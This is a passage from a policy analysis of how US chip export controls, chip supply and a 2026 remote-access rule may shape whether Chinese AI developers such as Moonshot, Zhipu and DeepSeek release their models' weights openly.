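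The large buyers would benefit first. Two of them, Alibaba and Tencent, sell cloud services and could use the chips to host other companies' open models. Moonshot might then lose customers to better-supplied hosts without having gained any chips itself. If Moonshot became more closed in 2027, its competitors' easier access to chips might be the reason.

### A larger supply of Ascend chips

Huawei could also supply more chips. Its Ascend chips would help developers serve their users, as the RTX cards would. Unlike Nvidia's chips, they would not weaken a developer's reasons to support Chinese hardware, and could strengthen them.

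| Extra chips | Shortage for serving | Shortage for training | Reasons to support Chinese chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200s reserved for training | Eases indirectly | Eases | Weaker |
| RTX PRO 5500 cards | Eases | Hardly changes | Weaker |
| Ascends | Eases | Eases, but less | As strong or stronger |

This difference can separate two of the explanations for open releases. If a developer closes its models after it gets plenty of chips of either kind, it was probably releasing them openly because it lacked the chips to serve them. If it closes them after getting Nvidia chips but keeps publishing after getting Ascends, the wish to build a market for Chinese chips probably matters more. If it keeps publishing in both cases, neither reason was necessary for its open releases.

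Extra Ascend chips would help less with research than with serving users. RAND estimated in 2025 that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips to match a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s. A developer could therefore have enough chips for its users but too few for large training runs. It would have one less reason to publish its models, but because it would still be behind the American leaders, it might still need the attention that a release brings.

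If Ascend chips were plentiful, Huawei would also have a stronger reason to want open models, because a popular one could then increase Ascend sales instead of mostly raising the price. A developer like Moonshot would benefit only if Huawei offered something in return, such as cheaper chips or help with its software.

Huawei is planning for a larger supply. Caixin Global's *Huawei’s Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025) reports that the company had announced four new Ascend chips for the following three years and that its founder, Ren, predicted a surplus of computing power. But Huawei still couldn't meet Chinese demand in October 2026, and if Liang's forecast for Chinese chips is right, a national surplus is some years away.

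A single company could have enough Ascends sooner. DeepSeek's reported order of 160,000 would equal about 100,000 H100s by Liang's rough conversion, or five times the Nvidia chips it had in May. DeepSeek already helps Huawei with software and plans to train on its chips, so it would have good reason to keep supporting Ascend. If it closed its models once it could easily serve all its users, that would be strong evidence that support for Chinese chips doesn't keep a developer's models open. If it kept releasing open models, Liang's beliefs would be enough to explain why.

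### What the American debate predicts about releases

The American debate over chip sales is mostly about Nvidia's market and China's progress, but it has some implications for open models. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", in remarks quoted by Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Kress argued in 2025 that America needed to win the support of every developer, including those in China. If they are right, Chinese developers with Nvidia chips will keep writing their software for CUDA, and their open models will run best on American hardware. This argument is about which chips the models are suited to, and is no reason to expect fewer releases.

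Opponents of the sales want to preserve the American lead by denying Chinese developers computing power, because they expect more chips to produce stronger Chinese models. If developers kept publishing those models, American companies would compete with better free models as well as better-equipped rivals. Competition would hurt American prices less if developers closed their models, because hosts could no longer offer the best Chinese models cheaply. The case against selling chips is therefore somewhat stronger if releases would continue.

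### Observations that would favour each prediction

Moonshot would be the best test, because it publishes its flagship models, has run short of chips and has no other large source of income. Signs that its shortage had ended would include open subscriptions and generous usage limits in the weeks after a popular launch. If Moonshot then withheld its next flagship, that would support the prediction that companies with more chips stop publishing their best models. The evidence would be stronger if Zhipu, with no comparable increase in chips, was still publishing its best model. If Zhipu also withheld its best model, a new rule from Beijing or weaker price competition might explain both decisions.

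Moonshot could also partially close its models. It published K3's weights ten days after unveiling the model. If the delay grew to six months, Moonshot could sell the model exclusively while it was most valuable and still call itself an open developer. It could also charge hosts a higher fee. Such changes seem more likely than a sudden end to releases, because they would bring in more revenue while keeping some of the fame and trust.

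The prediction that releases continue would be stronger if Moonshot released the weights of its next two flagship models promptly, on terms no stricter than K3's, while it had spare computing capacity. A single release would be weaker evidence, because Moonshot may have promised those weights before the chips arrived.

DeepSeek's risk policy makes its release decisions harder to interpret, because the company might withhold a model that equals the best closed ones on safety grounds. Its risk ratings could help explain these decisions if it discloses them. If DeepSeek had plenty of chips and withheld a model it had rated weaker than the strongest open one, concern about lost revenue would be a much better explanation than safety.

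## What tighter restrictions would do to releases

While most of the H200s stayed out of mainland China, the US government restricted access to chips that Chinese developers were already using. Its remote-access rule of 19 November 2026 is the best current example of tighter restrictions, but it had been in force for only about two weeks by early December.

### What the November rule licenses

BIS's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), applies to the companies that supply chips and run data centres, not to the Chinese developers who rent the chips. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use its advanced chips to give Chinese-headquartered companies "direct or indirect" access to the equivalent of more than about 760 H100s. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives the same threshold as about 330 of the newer B200s.

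The word "indirect" covers middlemen. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a possible example, a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba.

Morrison Foerster explains that an operator needs a licence if it begins to serve Chinese companies above the threshold after the chips arrive, even if it had no part in the original sale. Operators that were already doing so and miss the mid-February deadline for a licence will "face future export restrictions". That should worry operators that buy new Nvidia chips every year more than those content with the chips they have.

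A developer can't train a flagship model with the computing power the rule allows without a licence. The threshold of 12 million TPP is 1.5 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at 8-bit precision. If Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 35 trillion tokens, as Cunningham assumed, the main run took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations. Chips at the threshold would take about 17 months to perform that many operations if a third of their capacity went into useful work. They would be enough for experiments on small models.

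Serving is easier to split between sites than training, because each copy of a model answers its own users. About 760 H200s could hold at most 63 copies of K3, and a developer could rent another 760 elsewhere. But the rule counts data centres as one if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A service that sends each request to the least busy site might meet that test. The rule therefore threatens training more than serving, though a large service spread over many small sites would carry some legal risk.

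BIS will review applications case by case, so it may approve some rentals. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that users see. ByteDance and Alibaba can keep renting chips abroad for these systems, though ByteDance's suppliers would still need licences for large clusters that train or run Doubao. Moonshot and Zhipu mainly sell models, so the exemption helps them little.

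The rule also doesn't restrict published weights. If Moonshot rents 2,000 H100s in Japan to serve foreign customers, someone in the supply chain needs a licence. But a Japanese host that downloads K3 and runs it for its own Japanese customers seems to need no licence under this control, because it isn't supplying computing power to a Chinese company. This might be less clear if a contract gave Moonshot a share of the revenue, since the rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company.

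### Later models, weaker models and closed models

Tighter restrictions could reduce the supply of strong open models in several ways, and only one of them is a change in release policy.

| Outcome | What would show it | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer or later models | Longer gaps between flagships | Insiders report one delay and expect more |
| Weaker models | A wider gap on independent tests | Very little |
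| Closed models | Flagships whose weights stay private | GLM-5.4 launched without weights, but Zhipu promised them |

If Moonshot published one flagship a year instead of two, there would be fewer strong open models, though Moonshot would be just as open as before. The open share of Chinese models could also fall without any company changing its policy. For example, if ByteDance launches two closed models a year and Moonshot publishes two open ones, half of their combined releases are open. If Moonshot slows to one, that share falls to a third.

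The reported effects are mostly delays. Moonshot expects the gap between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing access, people familiar with the matter told Reuters (carried by The Business Times). Kimi K4 would then arrive around mid-2027, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents chips abroad to train its models. Cornelißen cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing K3.

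This forecast is a worst case, because BIS may grant licences and existing operators have 90 days to obtain them. Moonshot could also try to finish a main run within those 90 days. By the same arithmetic as before, a run the size of K3's would take about 4,300 rented H100s. Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Renting in Europe would avoid the extra licence requirement for chips sent to countries such as Malaysia, but the rule on remote access applies there too.

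Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person told Reuters that Zhipu had hoped to finish training and release it by the end of the year, but the new restrictions could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Zhipu has some protection because it has partly switched on a data centre of its own that runs on Chinese chips.

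On 23 November Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. GLM-5.4 is a looped transformer, which passes text through a block of its layers twice using the same weights. This adds computation for each token without using more memory for weights. Zhipu says the model matches others with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but *GLM-5.4 Runs Its Middle Layers Twice* (Maier, 2026) notes that the announcement gave no benchmark scores for it.

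There is no good evidence yet on whether GLM-5.4 is weaker than the model Zhipu would otherwise have released. In *GLM-5.4*, Willison (2026) asked the model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, an informal test he gives many models, and found the result about as good as GLM-5.3's. Looping isn't a sign of a chip shortage, since Thinking Machines Lab, an American developer that faces no export controls, released a looped model three days earlier.

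Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind their competitors. In May, Liang had already estimated that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind. These estimates evidently differ by more than the rule could have changed the gap in two weeks.

### GLM-5.4 and its missing weights

The first evidence on closed models is how GLM-5.4 was released. Europa Press' *La firma china Z.ai lanza su nuevo modelo GLM-5.4* (2026) described the model as launching with closed weights. In a statement quoted by Willison, Zhipu said it planned to publish the weights "responsibly after completing necessary safety hardening". 第一财经's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026) reports that subscribers to Zhipu's coding service got the model first and that the API would follow after a safety assessment. The API opened on 2 December at the previous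 model's price, according to IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026).

GLM-5.4 came out four days after the rule took effect, so the rule probably had little to do with these terms. The order of the launch also looks more like caution than a turn to closed models, because a company that only wanted to protect its revenue would have had little reason to hold back a paid API along with the weights.

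Zhipu doesn't seem to have been short of serving capacity. It raised many subscribers' allowance for GLM-5.4 to 1.5 times the usual amount, even though looping should make each token take more compute to produce. This may have been a short promotion. But if Zhipu did have spare chips, it had less need to get the weights to outside hosts quickly. The delay in releasing them would then fit the unserved-demand argument, though safety testing explains it just as well.

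Until Zhipu releases the weights, only it can sell the model, whatever the reason for the delay. Zhipu's announcement gave no release date for them, whereas Moonshot set a date for K3's weights and, as Cheung and Wang note, uploaded them a day early. If GLM-5.4's weights take months to appear, safety work will be hard to accept as the explanation, because the model is built on an older one.

Zhipu moved away from standard open licences before November. It published *GLM-5.3* under its own licence, and Amazon's Bedrock cloud service pays it a share of the revenue based on use. The remote-access rule can't have caused these terms, because it took effect later. DeepSeek reaffirmed its commitment to open weights on 3 December, two weeks after the rule took effect. So far, there is no clear case of a developer closing a model because of the rule.

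### The crackdown on distillation

During the same months, OpenAI and Anthropic were making their models harder to distil. Constantin reports that in September Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with its Claude models to Moonshot, and OpenAI said that users connected with Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning. Records of a strong model's reasoning are especially useful for training another model to solve similar problems.

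A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the new safeguards had slowed the company's work, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. One of the people who spoke about Zhipu said the same safeguards had partly caused the delay of GLM-5.5.

The timing suggests that other factors mattered more than the rule in causing GLM-5.5 to miss its November date. A model with 3 trillion parameters takes months to prepare, so one due in November should have been well advanced by the 19th. Data-centre operators may have begun turning Chinese customers away earlier because they expected the rule, but the Reuters report mentions the rule only as a cause of further delay.

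If both chips and distillation are restricted, it may be impossible to say how much each measure delayed later models, because distillation saves computing power. Suppose a flagship model takes 100 units of computing with distillation and 130 without it, and its developer has 20 units a month. With distillation, the model takes 5 months. Losing distillation alone adds 1.5 months and losing half the chips alone adds 5, but losing both adds 8, which is more than the two separate delays combined.

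Zhipu depends less than Moonshot on chips abroad, so comparing their release schedules could roughly indicate what is causing delays. If Moonshot's schedule slips much more than Zhipu's after February, the loss of rented chips is the more likely reason. If both slip equally, distillation is a better explanation, though Zhipu might also be having trouble training on Chinese chips.

The crackdown could affect whether Chinese developers release their models openly, as well as when. When American models are hard to copy, a strong open Chinese model becomes more useful to other Chinese developers, who can download it and train their own models on as many answers as their chips can generate. Moonshot would then help Zhipu more by publishing K4 than it did by publishing K3, which is a reason to keep K4 closed or at least publish it later. Neither company seems to have mentioned this.

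### How losing chips changes the decision to publish

Moonshot uses the chips it rents abroad for training, so losing them wouldn't immediately reduce the number it has for serving users. But it might move some training onto chips at home that now serve users. In the earlier fixed-price example, demand was 10 and the developer's capacity was 4, so 60% of demand could go to outside hosts without reducing the developer's sales. If the developer moves a quarter of its chips to training, its capacity falls to 3 and that share rises to 70%, which makes publishing the weights safer.

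If the price is flexible, the same loss of chips has the opposite effect. Suppose users spend 10 whatever the price. A closed developer with a capacity of 3 still takes in 10, but after publishing it would take in only 3, so publishing costs it 7 instead of 6. Which effect is stronger depends on how easily Moonshot's customers could switch to DeepSeek or another open model, which they could probably do fairly easily.

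The rule may also help outside hosts. The Business Times links to reports that Asian data centres were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip had fallen 7% since the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. Other factors may also have lowered the price. But if Chinese tenants leave and rents fall, non-Chinese hosts can run Kimi more cheaply, possibly on some of the chips that Moonshot can no longer rent. That makes outside hosting more attractive, although Moonshot could get much of the benefit by licensing closed weights to a few hosts.

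Longer gaps between flagships, by contrast, give developers a reason to keep models closed. Much of the fame from publishing a model comes at once, but the developer loses exclusive revenue for as long as the model is its best. Suppose the fame is worth 5 units and the lost revenue is 0.6 units a month. If flagships are six months apart, publishing costs 3.6 and the developer publishes, but if they are twelve months apart, it costs 7.2 and the developer keeps the model closed. It could also sell the model exclusively for four months and then publish it, which would reduce the cost to 4.8, though a late release would bring less fame. The calculation assumes that rivals don't overtake the model. If DeepSeek released a better open model after six months, Moonshot would have little exclusive revenue left to protect.

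Having less money makes this harder for Chinese developers. According to figures that Cheung and Wang cite, America's four biggest technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese equivalents spent less than $40 billion. If scarce chips also make each flagship model more expensive, the developer has to earn more from it.

Investors may want that income without insisting on closed weights. 第一财经 reported in October that Zhipu's shares had risen more than 5% as Amazon's Bedrock began offering GLM-5.3 and paying Zhipu by use. Shareholders seem to have welcomed this revenue even though anyone could download the model's weights. One day's share price is weak evidence, but it suggests that pressure from investors could lead to stricter terms for hosts instead of closed models.

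A wider gap with American models has a less certain effect. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, said in January that the gap in performance and computing power might not have narrowed at all. If it grows, customers will pay less for a closed Chinese model because they can buy a better American one, so the developer gives up less by publishing. Yang Zhilin, Moonshot's founder, said in 2024 that companies that had fallen behind might publish their models. But a weaker model attracts less attention on release, although the loss may be small if other open models are held back too. K4, for example, could arrive late and trail the best American models by a long way but still be the strongest model available to download.

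Tighter restrictions could also give Moonshot a reason to support Chinese chips, something it has had little reason to do so far. If it needs Huawei's chips to train K4, it could offer Huawei a popular model that runs well on them. But Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, and Moonshot could share the weights with it privately. American policy also limits the market for Ascends outside China. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reports that BIS warned in May 2025 that companies using certain Ascend chips risk violating US export controls, with penalties up to imprisonment. Most foreign hosts will therefore keep running Kimi on other hardware.

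Tighter restrictions increase demand inside China for models that customers can keep. Cheung and Wang explain that with a closed Chinese model, a ministry or bank would not have to send data abroad, but the provider could still cut off the service. Only having the weights removes that risk. Each new American restriction makes the danger of depending on a supplier clearer to such customers, and a developer that wants their business has to give them the weights in some form, though it could do so under a private contract.

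### Releases after the controls of 2022, 2023 and 2025

We can learn little about releases from the first controls, which took effect in October 2022. OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, and Chinese companies had no comparable market in which to choose between selling a model and giving it away. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the controls' aim as restricting exports that would advance China's military modernization and surveillance, whereas the stated aim of the 2026 rule includes making it harder for Chinese companies to train advanced models.

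| Tightening | What developers could still use | Flagship releases afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A800s and H800s | Too early for a useful comparison |
| October 2023 | H20s, chips rented abroad | Four of the main developers stayed closed through 2024, DeepSeek published |
| January to April 2025 | Existing stocks, chips rented abroad, Ascends | Zhipu and Moonshot published flagships in July |
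| November 2026 | Chips in China, small or licensed rentals abroad | Zhipu launched GLM-5.4 before publishing its weights |

The October 2023 revision is a better test, because Chinese companies were selling large models by then. Zhipu, Moonshot, Baidu and MiniMax all kept their flagships closed in 2024, so tightening alone didn't make them open those models. But they could get around the restrictions by buying H20s, which were still available, to serve users and by renting restricted chips abroad. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) notes that their foreign subsidiaries now needed a licence to receive such chips.

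In 2025 the restrictions reached the chips that Chinese developers used to serve users. This tightening affected serving most directly, and it is the only one after which closed developers began releasing open weights, which fits the unserved-demand argument. But R1's success came at about the same time, so the July releases by Zhipu and Moonshot are weak evidence that the chip restrictions had an effect.

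### Expectations for GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4

If BIS refuses most licences, flagship models would most likely be released later, at least Moonshot's. Chinese models would probably also fall further behind American ones, since developers with fewer chips can test fewer ideas and American developers face no such limit. A general turn to closed models seems less likely, because Moonshot would still need other companies' chips to reach foreign users and would find those chips harder to rent itself.

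It is more plausible that developers will wait longer to release weights and charge hosts higher fees. Both would let a developer earn more from a model that has to last a year, and Zhipu and Moonshot had already started moving in that direction before the rule. Moonshot's K4 will be the more informative release because Moonshot loses more chips than Zhipu. If Moonshot publishes K4's weights within a few weeks and eases its terms for hosts, it will have needed outside capacity more than revenue. If it withholds the weights for half a year while its own service has room for new customers, the need for revenue is the better explanation.

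Restricting the models themselves would have a very different effect. Cheung and Wang note that by July the discussion in Washington had shifted towards banning open-weight models by country of origin, or requiring labels that show where a model comes from. A ban would stop American hosts from serving Kimi, however many chips they had. Moonshot would then lose the extra capacity and the American customers it gains by publishing its weights, and would have to decide whether users in China and elsewhere were reason enough to keep publishing them.
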